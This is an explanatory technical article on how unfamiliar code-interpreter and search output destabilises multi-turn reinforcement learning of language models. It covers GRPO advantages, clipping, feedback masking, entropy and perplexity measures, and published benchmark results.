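# Out-of-distribution tool feedback in tool-integrated language-model reasoning

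## How a language model reasons with a code interpreter

In tool-integrated reasoning (TIR), a language model solves a problem by alternating between writing text or code and reading what a tool returns. The tool is often a code interpreter, which runs the model's code in a sealed environment and returns whatever the code printed, but it can also be a search engine. A code interpreter is useful because language models make mistakes in long calculations that Python would get right.

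The tool's reply is text the model did not write, such as an error report (a traceback), an empty output, a page of digits or a notice that the code ran out of time. Some of this text is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the model's training. After reading it, the model may write worse in later turns, and reinforcement learning on the resulting records can break down altogether. Most of the evidence on that breakdown comes from open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), so it may not apply to the largest commercial systems.

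### A two-turn example

*SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) includes the full record of a 7-billion-parameter model solving a competition problem about a tetrahedron. Near the end, the model has arrived at a radius of $20\sqrt{21}/63$, and the problem asks for the sum of the three integers in that expression. This last step, treated as a separate question, is about the smallest possible complete example of tool-integrated reasoning.

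| Part | Content | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | The question: find $m+n+p$ for $m=20$, $n=21$, $p=63$ | The person setting the problem |
| $l_0$ | A sentence announcing the calculation, then a short Python script that stores the three values and prints their sum | The model |
| $f_0$ | The number 104, behind a label saying that a code result follows | The interpreter (the surrounding software adds the label) |
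| $l_1$ | A sentence stating the sum, with 104 as the final answer | The model |

Each stretch of model text, $l_0$ or $l_1$, is a turn. A turn normally ends in a tool call or a final answer. A void turn contains neither a complete code block nor an answer. The text $f_0$ is tool feedback, and the whole record, $(q, l_0, f_0, l_1)$, is a trajectory. If $l_1$ had contained more code instead of an answer, the interpreter would have returned $f_1$, and the model would have gone on to $l_2$.

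Ordinary software halts the model as soon as a code block is complete, runs the code, appends the output to the text and lets the model resume. Xue and colleagues make the halt strict so that the model cannot invent the output itself. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (Bai, Min and colleagues, 2025) compares a halting rule that waits for a particular stop marker with one that looks for a whole, well-formed code block. Under the first rule, a model that finishes its code but does not emit the marker straight away can miss the chance to have the code run, or send noise to the interpreter.

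Before turn $k$, the model's context contains the question and every earlier turn and reply, $(q, l_0, f_0, \ldots, l_{k-1}, f_{k-1})$. Nothing is removed, so a strange output at turn 0 is still in the context at turn 4.

### Tokens, probabilities and the two kinds of starting model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model's rule for assigning these probabilities is called a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the model's parameters. $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid o_{<t})$ is the probability of token $o_t$ given all the tokens before it. The probability of a sequence is the product of these token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and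 0.95 have a combined probability of about 0.68.

One can compute the same sum for text that the model did not write. Running the policy over the interpreter's output gives the probability it would have assigned to each token, which may be very small for a traceback or a forty-digit fraction.

A base model has learned only to predict the next token across a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. Base models do badly when given an interpreter without training to use it. Xue and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model from Alibaba, scored 51.9% on a set of 500 competition problems without a tool and 18.0% with one. The 32-billion-parameter version's score fell less, from 43.1% to 37.0%, and it improved slightly on a harder exam. By contrast, Bai and colleagues report that an instruction-tuned Qwen model averaged 27.3% on five benchmarks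 without code and 40.2% with it. That model had also specialised in mathematics, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of instruction tuning. Still, a small base model seems to need training before an interpreter helps it.

### Learning from the final answer

That training is usually reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and an optimiser adjusts $\theta$ to make high-scoring attempts more probable. In most TIR work, the checker scores only the final answer, not the individual turns. For example, *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), whose tool is a search engine, rewards an exact match with the reference answer. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

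Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the method that most of these studies use to turn such scores into an update. For each question the policy produces a group of $G$ trajectories with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$. Each trajectory then gets an advantage, a number saying how much better or worse it did than its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

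Suppose one of four attempts at the sum above is right and three are wrong, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. They average 0.1875, whose square root is 0.433. The successful trajectory has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four would give 1.5 and −0.5.) Using rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 gives the same advantages, because the formula removes the offset and the scale.

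Every token in a trajectory receives the trajectory's advantage. If the model writes flawless code in $l_0$ and then misinterprets the output in $l_1$, the code tokens also receive an advantage of −0.58.

The size of the update depends on how evenly the group is split between right and wrong attempts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong rewards and $k$ successes in $G$ attempts, the update for one question is the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, times a direction pointing from the wrong attempts towards the right ones. A group that is all right or all wrong has a standard deviation of zero, so it produces no update. They estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

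A rare outcome is weighted heavily. One failure among sixteen attempts gets an advantage of −3.87, while each of the fifteen successes gets 0.26. Dividing by the standard deviation is contested for reasons like this, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop it, though this would give less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers.

### Keeping each update small

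Sampling trajectories is slow, so trainers reuse a batch for several updates. After the first of these, the policy that $\theta$ now describes is no longer the one that wrote the text. The importance ratio tracks the difference, token by token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_{i,t} \mid o_{i,<t})}$$

It starts at 1. If a token had probability 0.50 when the old policy sampled it and has 0.60 now, the ratio is 1.2. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the clipped objective that GRPO later took over. Each token contributes

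$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\;\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio inside the given band and $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. For a token from the successful trajectory, the optimiser gains by raising its probability from 0.50 to 0.60 and gains nothing beyond that. For a token from a failed one, it gains by lowering the probability to 0.40 and then stops.

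Taking the minimum makes the clipping asymmetric. Suppose a token from a failed trajectory becomes three times as probable, perhaps as a side effect of updates aimed at other tokens. A token that began at a probability of 0.001 needs to gain only 0.002 for this to happen. The unclipped term is $3 \times -0.58 \approx -1.73$ and the clipped term is $1.2 \times -0.58 \approx -0.69$, so the minimum is −1.73. Clipping therefore doesn't limit how far the ratio can rise when the advantage is negative. Schulman and colleagues intended the objective to ignore a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the objective.

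The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks with small networks, where the method had a normalised score of 0.82 with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Researchers training language models have since used other values. Xue and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 on the lower side and 0.28 on the upper side. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10 in one stage and warned that low values cut off the gradient for many tokens and high values can destabilise training. Many versions of GRPO also subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. Several TIR studies omit this penalty, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) and the work of Bai and colleagues, who argue that it hinders exploration.

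### Leaving tool text out of the loss

So far, nothing here distinguishes the model's tokens from the interpreter's. If the successful attempt's +1.73 were applied to the whole trajectory, it would also apply to the interpreter's "104", and training would teach the model to imitate an interpreter. In a failed attempt, training would lower the probability of text that the model did not generate.

Feedback masking removes those terms. Every token gets a mask value $m_{i,t}$, which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if the tool did. Write $C_{i,t}$ for the clipped term of the previous section and $n_i$ for the number of tokens in trajectory $i$ that the model wrote, which is the sum of its mask values. The full objective that Xue and colleagues use is then

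$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{t} \frac{m_{i,t}\,C_{i,t}}{G\,n_i}\Big]$$

In the small example, both the sum and the length it is divided by include the tokens of $l_0$ and $l_1$ but exclude those of $f_0$.

Jin and colleagues adopted the mask because optimising retrieved passages "can lead to unintended learning dynamics". To test it, they trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model with and without the mask, using PPO, the 2017 algorithm that GRPO is based on. PPO estimates advantages with a second, learned model instead of a group average. Across seven question-answering sets, the average exact-match score was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, and the masked version scored higher on all seven. This is good evidence for masking, but it comes from one small model and one algorithm. The feedback was also Wikipedia text, which is much closer to ordinary prose than a traceback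 is, so the size of the effect could be quite different with a code interpreter. Other groups masked for similar reasons. *R1-Searcher* (2025) treats retrieved documents as observations of the environment that the model is not meant to generate, and *R-Search* (2025) warns of noise in the gradient.

What the mask cannot do is take the feedback out of the context. The probability of the second turn is

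$$\pi_\theta(l_1 \mid q, l_0, f_0) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(l_{1,t} \mid q, l_0, f_0, l_{1,<t})$$

and $f_0$ stands to the right of the bar in every factor. The mask deletes the terms in which the policy would be predicting $f_0$. It leaves alone all the terms in which the policy is predicting something else on the strength of $f_0$, and those are the terms that training uses. Xue and colleagues call masking "insufficient" for this reason. The mask also means that the policy gets no direct practice at predicting tool output, which is where the case for training on feedback tokens begins.

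The *Search-R1* experiments are consistent with this reading but do not prove it. The method also applies the mask under GRPO, but the reward in the GRPO runs collapsed after many steps while PPO stayed stable. Something other than training on tool tokens must have contributed to the collapse, though the comparison does not identify it.

### Where training starts

Reinforcement learning commonly starts from one of two kinds of initial policy. Zero RL starts from a base model, with no fine-tuning on demonstrations. *DeepSeek-R1* made this approach well known. Its R1-Zero model, trained this way without tools, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. The other choice is to fine-tune the base model on example solutions first, a step known as a cold start. DeepSeek did this for the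 R1 model, using thousands of examples it had gathered.

The cold-start examples that Payoungkhamdee and colleagues describe contain code and its outputs, with the outputs masked from the loss. A model trained on them has therefore been trained to write sensible text after interpreter output before RL begins. A base model under zero RL may have had tracebacks in its pretraining data, but it has not been trained to use one to finish a solution.

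Writers use the terms slightly differently. Xue and colleagues use "zero RL" only for runs that start from a general base model, which excludes runs from Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra mathematical training.

### Contexts the model never learned to continue

The underlying problem is distribution shift, which has long been known in sequential prediction. A model learns to predict the next item from mostly good contexts that somebody else produced. When it runs by itself, each output becomes part of the next context, so a mistake can leave it in a context unlike those it learned from. Similarly, a learner driver who has only watched an expert keep to the middle of the lane hasn't seen how to recover after drifting onto the verge.

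The number of bad steps a policy takes depends on whether it recovers from its mistakes. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability 0.01 at each of 20 steps. If it always recovers by the next step, the expected number of bad steps is 0.2. If a mistake leaves it in a state it never learned to continue from, and every later step also goes wrong, the expected number is about 2. As long as mistakes are rare, the expected number grows in proportion to the length of the sequence with recovery, and roughly with the square of the length without it.

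Reinforcement learning closes part of this gap, since the policy trains on trajectories that it produced itself, including its mistakes. But the policy did not produce the tool feedback $f_0$, so in tool-integrated reasoning the context can become unfamiliar even when the model makes no mistake, because a correct script may print unusual output. Bai and colleagues list this shift as one of three sources of instability in their own training, along with badly placed halting rules and a fixed limit on tool calls. They say the shifts accumulate as the model uses the tool more often.

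Odd feedback is not always harmful. Earlier in the tetrahedron record, the interpreter returned nested square roots so long that the software cut the output off at 512 characters. In its next turn, the model wrote that the expressions needed simplifying and rewrote the script, and the new script printed the radius.

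## What makes a tool response unfamiliar, and how this is measured

"Out-of-distribution" has at least three meanings in work on tool feedback, and an output can fit one of them without fitting the others.

Tool feedback is sometimes called unfamiliar because the model would have given its tokens a low probability. It can also be unfamiliar in context, when the question, the turns so far and the feedback together are unlike anything the model learned to continue. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) describes this second case when it lists return formats, error states, null values and corrective instructions that are "absent or rare in training". Sometimes the problem is instead that the feedback is false or uninformative.

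The table applies these descriptions to outputs that a code interpreter might return. Its entries are expectations for a small base model, not measurements.

| Interpreter output | Improbable tokens? | Unfamiliar context? | Bad content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traceback, because the script misspells a variable name | At the start, after which it follows a stock pattern | Yes, if the model has never repaired code in the middle of a solution | No, it gives the line and the error |
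| Nothing, because the script never prints its result | There are hardly any tokens | Yes | Unusable, though not false |
| Several hundred correct digits | Nearly every digit | Often | No |
| A notice that the code ran out of time | At the start | Depends on how many timeouts came up in training | True, but contains no result |
| The first 512 characters of a longer number | Nearly every digit | Often | Yes, if the model takes the fragment for the whole |
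| A stale value, because the session kept an old variable | No more than the correct value, unless the model can do the sum itself | No | False |

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term even more broadly, calling all tool feedback inherently out-of-distribution because it comes from outside the model. That definition covers a correct "104" as well as a page of error messages, so it can't explain why only some outputs do harm.

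### The probability of the feedback

The most direct measurement is the probability that the policy gives each token of the tool's output. Researchers usually report the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln p$, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 6.9 for one with probability 0.001. Perplexity is the exponential of the average. *TAPO* (2026), a training method for language-model agents, applies it to the environment's true reply and nothing else, given the current state $s$ and the action $a$. For one reply with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$ this is

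$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \ln \pi_\theta(y_i \mid s, a, y_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model predicted every token with certainty.

Xue and colleagues use token probabilities to support their claim that interpreter output is out-of-distribution. In one trajectory plotted token by token, the feedback in the early turns contains tokens with extremely low probabilities, which they take as confirmation. The model's own text has high probabilities in the first turn, contains low-probability stretches in the next two, and is nonsense by the fourth.

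However, a tool output's low probability is only weak evidence that it is out-of-distribution, because useful outputs are often improbable too. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $-\ln p$ of information, so calling the interpreter would add almost nothing if the model already gave the right answer a probability of 0.99.

A tool response can have a very low probability without being unfamiliar. A model trained only on random digits can do no better than give each digit a probability of one in ten, so any particular forty-digit string has a probability of $10^{-40}$, even though the training data consisted entirely of such strings. A better sign of unfamiliarity is a token much less probable than expected given the model's own uncertainty. For the random digits, the negative log-likelihood is 2.3 per digit, which is also its expected value. But if a model gives a probability of 0.99 to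 a blank line and the interpreter returns a token to which the model gave a probability of one in a million, the negative log-likelihood is 13.8, while its expected value was below 0.2.

In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined what the improbable tokens are. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 150 steps in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and used it to score the probability of about 37,000 feedback tokens. Human evaluators reviewed 1,000 of the least probable tokens and classed 81% as surface noise, mostly product codes, and only 0.2% as critical to the task. The letters "JR" in the middle of one product code had a probability of $9.4 \times 10^{-13}$. In a ten-token output whose other nine tokens each had a probability of 0.9, this token would raise the perplexity from 1.1 to 17.5.

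By then the model had trained on the shop's pages for 150 steps, so the format was familiar in the ordinary sense, but the codes stayed improbable because nobody could guess them. Memory addresses and file paths in a traceback probably stay improbable for the same reason, though WebShop has no interpreter and the study did not test this.

A model can also get much better at using feedback while getting slightly worse at predicting it. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, Lu and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO training raised a model's perplexity on the environment's replies from 1.81 to 1.98. The same kind of training raised that model's success rate from 4.1% to 70.0%.

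How well a model predicts tool output may still matter. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) measured the negative log-likelihood of terminal output on 300 held-out trajectories. After fine-tuning on its actions alone, the model predicted this output less well than the base model did, which the study suggests may partly explain weaker reinforcement learning afterwards. The study also breaks the measurement down by token position and type of content. This is sensible because every output in its data begins with "New Terminal Output:", and memorising that label improves a model's average even if it has learned nothing about terminals.

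### The probability of the next turn

One can avoid the problem of informative outputs by scoring the model's reply to the feedback instead of the feedback. If the interpreter prints forty unpredictable digits and the model goes on to use them with confidence, this measure stays low. Averaged over the tokens of turn $k$, it is

$$-\frac{1}{|l_k|}\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(l_{k,t} \mid q, l_0, f_0, \ldots, l_{k-1}, f_{k-1}, l_{k,<t})$$

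Deng and colleagues computed the negative log-likelihood of responses on the first 50 training questions of Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, with a search engine as the tool. For both models, the negative log-likelihood rose with every additional round of tool use. They attribute the rise to a persistent mismatch between the policy and the contexts that the tool creates.

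That reading is reasonable, but a rise from round to round could have other causes. Later turns follow longer contexts, and questions that lead to a third search are probably harder than those that lead to only one. Separating these explanations would require replacing the search results with familiar text of the same length. Fifty questions is also a small sample, and we can learn little about tracebacks from Wikipedia passages.

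The same study also gives a reason not to use this measure during training. At first, the 3-billion-parameter model's opening turn had a higher likelihood than the turn after the feedback. Around step 110 the order reversed because the opening turn's likelihood had fallen faster, even though the model writes that turn before receiving any tool feedback. Deng and colleagues attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which training that should raise the probability of correct responses lowers it instead. A low next-turn likelihood partway through a training run may therefore come from the training rather than the feedback. Comparing kinds of feedback at one fixed checkpoint would avoid this problem.

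### Entropy just after a tool call

The negative log-likelihood depends on which tokens the model happened to draw. Entropy covers every token $v$ that it could have drawn at position $t$:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v \mid o_{<t}) \ln \pi_\theta(v \mid o_{<t})$$

Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.06. For text that the model sampled itself, the average negative log-likelihood estimates the entropy, and Lu and colleagues use it this way. The two measures can differ when the model scores text from another source.

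In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025), entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call. It also tended to rise early in the reasoning, before any call, but to a lower level. The rise after a call was larger for an agent with a search engine than for one with a Python interpreter. In *Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning*, Chen, Dong and Dou (2026) tracked entropy from one call to the next, using the *Search-R1* model on question-answering datasets. Entropy rose after the tool's reply, fluctuated, and then dropped sharply before the next call. The two studies are not fully independent, because Chen, Dong and Dou also worked on the earlier paper.

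Dong and colleagues attribute the rise in entropy to a distributional shift between the external feedback and the model's internal reasoning. Their own comparison of tools doesn't fit this explanation well. Search results are ordinary prose, which makes up much of a language model's training data, while bare numbers from an interpreter are arguably less familiar, so Python should have produced the larger rise if entropy tracked unfamiliarity. Dong and colleagues explain the gap by noting that search returns informative text while Python returns deterministic numbers. That is a different explanation, in which entropy rises more after search because a passage leaves the model with more sensible things to say next than a number does. The two agents also worked on different kinds of task, so the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

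Later results weaken the link further. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, compared the average entropy of the whole reasoning segment after a call, $r_k$, with that of the segment before it:

$$\Delta H_k = H(r_k) - H(r_{k-1})$$

Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, and had another language model judge each tool call good or poor. Across mathematics, search and deep-search tasks, good calls lowered the Qwen model's entropy by an average of 0.025 and poor ones raised it by 0.019. The Llama model's entropy fell by an average of 0.024 after good calls and rose by 0.011 after poor ones. They describe the fall after good calls as consistent, but their figures show that Llama's entropy rose by 0.001 after good search calls.

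These findings contradict the earlier ones less than they seem to. Entropy can jump for thirty tokens and still be lower on average over the next three hundred, which is roughly the pattern Chen and colleagues describe. A report of rising or falling entropy is therefore hard to interpret without the measurement window and the baseline.

*AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent measurements, on the larger models Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Entropy often fell after tool feedback, in trajectories that ended in wrong answers as well as right ones. Some long, failed trajectories had low entropy throughout. The study computes entropy from only the most probable candidate tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Even with this approximation, a model can evidently be confident and wrong after reading tool output. The objection about informative feedback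 doesn't apply to entropy, but high entropy may reflect a real choice between good options, and low entropy may accompany an error.

### Microsoft's post-tool diagnostics

The measures so far take one model at a time. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) compares two policies on the same text, and treats the text that follows tool output separately from the rest. For each token $a$ in state $s$, the quantity is the absolute log-ratio

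$$|r| = \left|\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right|$$

This resembles the importance ratio, but its denominator comes from a reference policy, which need not be the policy that sampled the text. The diagnostic is the 95th percentile of $|r|$, computed separately for text-only and post-tool contexts.

Microsoft noticed instability late in long training runs and reproduced the pattern on a small scale. As training went on, the 95th percentile stayed level or fell in text-only contexts but grew steadily in post-tool contexts. Overall averages of loss, reward and entropy showed no matching spikes. Plots of the full distribution from early, middle and late training show the post-tool tail stretching towards larger values, so the result does not depend on the choice of percentile. The growth was much weaker when the experimenters constrained the tool outputs. Training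 setups that Microsoft calls "drift-aware" also reduced the growth, but the account has no description of how they work.

A made-up batch shows how an average can miss this. Suppose a tenth of the tokens follow tool output, and for a tenth of those the log-ratio climbs from 0.5 to 3. The 95th percentile for post-tool text then goes from 0.5 to 3, while the mean of $|r|$ over the whole batch rises by only 0.025. The probability ratio for the affected tokens is now $e^3$, about 20, and its square is about 400. Microsoft's argument is that the variance of the gradient grows with the average of this squared ratio:

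$$\mathrm{Var}[\hat g] \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^2\right]$$

One token in a hundred has just added 4 to an average that would otherwise be near 1.

Microsoft describes the training data as a mixture, $d(s) = (1-\alpha)\,d_{\text{text}}(s) + \alpha\,d_{\text{tool}}(s)$, in which the post-tool share $\alpha$ grows during training. In post-tool contexts, the reference policy often gives the chosen tokens little probability, so a modest change in the policy produces a large ratio. Microsoft expects the problem to matter less when tool outputs follow a narrow, fixed format, or when the policy is effectively frozen after tool calls.

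The supporting measure is effective sample size, which estimates how many equally weighted samples a set of unequal weights $w_i$ is equivalent to. The usual formula is $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 99 tokens have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 20, the effective sample size is about 28. In Microsoft's runs it fell as the post-tool tail grew, but it is sensitive to the window and the batch structure, and Microsoft advises against reading much into its absolute values.

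Microsoft describes the reproduction as intentionally small, with short horizons, and designed more for clear diagnosis than for statistical power. It uses an instruction-tuned, open-weight model that the company does not name. Ordinary learning could also explain part of the growth, because a policy moves away from its reference wherever it learns something, and a model that is new to a tool has most to learn just after the tool replies. The absolute value makes the result harder to interpret because it treats a token that has become twenty times less probable the same as one that has become twenty times more probable, although only the second kind inflates the variance.

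The constrained outputs are the best evidence that the feedback affects the tail, because the experimenters changed the feedback and the tail then changed. But constraining an output can remove information as well as odd formatting, and the experiment does not show which of these caused the change.

### Measuring harm by its results

None of these probabilities detects a stale value that looks like a fresh one. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) measures harm without using them. It runs the same agent loop under three conditions: the tool returns accurate evidence, misleading evidence, or no evidence, in which case the model must rely on what it learned in training. The tool's benefit is how much better the model does with accurate evidence than with none. If the model does worse with misleading evidence than with none, the tool has done harm. One kind of misleading evidence is fluent, on-topic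 paragraphs from other pages related to the same question, which a check for improbable tokens could easily miss. Benchmarks of faulty tool outputs extend this approach to many more kinds of error.

Conversely, a model can fail to use good feedback. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79 to 81% of runs but used it in only 37 to 50%. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of phone apps, agents read in over 90% of attempts that a command "returns the complete solution to this task", but exploited it in under 7%. A filter that discarded surprising feedback might have removed this line, even though it was the most valuable information in the context.

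Comparisons of outcomes therefore avoid the whole objection, whereas next-turn likelihood, entropy and post-tool log-ratios avoid only the part about informative feedback, as does comparing the model's next tokens with those of a stronger teacher model on the same context. However, success rates need many runs and do not locate the token where things went wrong. Comparing outcomes could also separate the effect of an unfamiliar context from that of bad content. An experimenter would give the model the same error once as a raw traceback and once as a plain sentence, keeping the question and earlier turns fixed, so that any difference in success would be due to the form of the feedback.

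## How one unfamiliar output affects later turns

Xue and colleagues attribute the instability of multi-turn training to tool feedback that is unlike the model's training data. In their account, this feedback enters the context and makes the model's next turn more random, so improbable tokens come up more often. Those tokens stay in the context, making it even less like the training data for the turn after that. Xue and colleagues call this growing gap distributional drift. It builds up within a single trajectory, whereas the shift that Bai and colleagues described four months earlier, in May 2025, builds up over training.

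A small rise in randomness can matter because a turn contains many tokens. If each token has a 0.0001 chance of being one from which the model can't recover, a 200-token turn has about a 2% chance of containing at least one such token. If unfamiliar feedback raises the chance per token to 0.005, the chance for the turn rises to about 63%.

The output $f_0$ can affect the third turn, $l_2$, in two ways. The model conditions on $f_0$ directly, since it is still in the context, and also on $l_1$, which $f_0$ has influenced. If most of the harm comes directly from $f_0$, cleaning up the tool's output should prevent it. If most of it comes through $l_1$, the model's own bad text would keep causing harm even after someone deleted $f_0$.

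### From a missing print statement to a void turn

Xue and colleagues say drift often ends in a void turn, such as partial code, repetitive text, or a response that stops too soon because the model sampled an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of its text. They also say void turns are rare in successful trajectories, and they built a training filter on that observation.

The trajectory in the table was made up as an example, not recorded from a real model. The task is to count the integers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by 3 or 7, and the answer is 428.

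| Turn | What the model writes | What the interpreter returns |
|---|---|---|
| $l_0$ | A correct script that stores the total as `count` and ends with the bare line `count` | Nothing, because a script displays only what it prints |
| $l_1$ | A remark that the value still needs printing, then a new script, `print(count)` | A traceback ending in `NameError: name 'count' is not defined`, because each script runs afresh |
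| $l_2$ | "The name is not the defined of the range", then an opened code block, the words `for n in` and an end-of-sequence token | Nothing, because there is no complete block to run |

The first mistake is understandable because a notebook would have displayed the value of that last line. The second turn is also sensible, but it makes the context worse. Only $l_2$ contains improbable text, and even there the most likely continuation may have been a complete script that printed 428. After this void turn, the model would have to continue from a context containing a blank output, a traceback, a garbled sentence and half a loop.

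Errors like the one in $l_1$ are common. *PruneTIR* (2026) tests a method for removing tool calls from the context while a model works. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B's two most frequent errors on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) were undefined names and syntax errors.

A void turn can also occur without drift. The definition includes turns in which the model writes a sound paragraph of algebra and stops, or reaches the length limit in the middle of a good script.

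### The records behind the hypothesis

The main evidence is a four-turn trajectory whose token probabilities Xue and colleagues plotted. The third turn was void, meaning it contained neither a tool call nor an answer, and the fourth was nonsensical. That order fits the hypothesis, but this is one trajectory, and nobody reran it with a different tool output.

A second example in the appendix to *SimpleTIR* comes from the finished 7-billion-parameter model, not from a failing training run. The model was solving an AIME 2024 problem that asks for the radius of a triangle's inscribed circle. The correct answer is 192/5, but the model's script returned 4822752356869193/2251799813685248. The model then wrote that the calculation seemed overly complex and tried to reason in words instead. Its text broke down into phrases such as "sum ratio sorts in idlegate ration", both in a void turn and after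 it.

The number is strange only because the script divided 544 by 254 in floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision, and then converted the result to an exact fraction. The nonsense after the number makes this look like drift, but exact division would have given 272/127, a much simpler fraction but also the wrong answer.

The model had also gone wrong long before this output. In its first turn, it places a line of centres parallel to two sides of the triangle, which is impossible because the sides meet. The comments in its script are already hard to follow, and one reads "This total covers height only parallelly". The printed record omits some passages, so an earlier tool output may have contributed. Still, a model struggling with a hard problem tends to produce bad code, odd outputs and confused prose together, whether or not the outputs cause the confusion.

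To isolate the cause, Xue and colleagues also trained a single-turn version, in which the model writes only one response with an optional code block. The single-turn version trained smoothly and reached a higher score, while the multi-turn run collapsed, with repeated spikes in the size of the gradient. Plain multi-turn training of Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 20.8% on AIME 2024 within 1,000 steps, slightly below the 22.1% they report for a text-only baseline.

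The comparison is good evidence that something in the feedback loop causes the trouble. It is weaker evidence that unfamiliar text is the cause, because the multi-turn run also has longer contexts, more chances to break the required format, and a single final reward that covers more decisions. Paraphrasing the tool's output, as suggested earlier for tracebacks, would separate the effect of unfamiliar text from these other factors. A second test could take second turns that the model wrote after a paraphrase and place them after the original output instead. If the third turns were then sound, the original output must do most of its harm by changing what the model writes in the second turn.

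Kevin, a model for writing GPU code, broke down in a similar way. Across several runs, its responses became repetitive or nonsensical around steps 35 to 40. Its developers, quoted in the first SimpleTIR report (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, July 2025), suspected that the model had "deviated into a region of instability", which could happen for many reasons besides tool feedback.

The July report also lists entropy collapse as a symptom, meaning that the policy became more certain during training, while the September paper describes later turns as highly random. Both can be true, since a policy may grow more certain over training and still become erratic late in a trajectory. In the conference abstract, Xue and colleagues blame "harmful negative samples" that result from drift and compounding errors, so they attribute the problem partly to ordinary mistakes.

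### Untrained models with and without the tool

If unfamiliar feedback does harm, it should lower the accuracy of base models even before any reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues tested the two Qwen2.5 base models on the 500 competition problems mentioned earlier (MATH500) and on five other sets. They sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

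| Problem set | 7B, no tool | 7B, with tool | 32B, no tool | 32B, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 51.9 | 18.0 | 43.1 | 37.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 21.7 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 20.0 |
| Olympiad | 15.4 | 6.2 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 5.2 |

The interpreter lowers scores on the easier sets and raises the larger model's scores on the three hardest. One plausible explanation is that the tool can disrupt a model's solution as well as help with calculation. Disruption could then lower scores a lot where the model can already solve half the problems in words, while even an unreliable calculator would help where it solves almost none.

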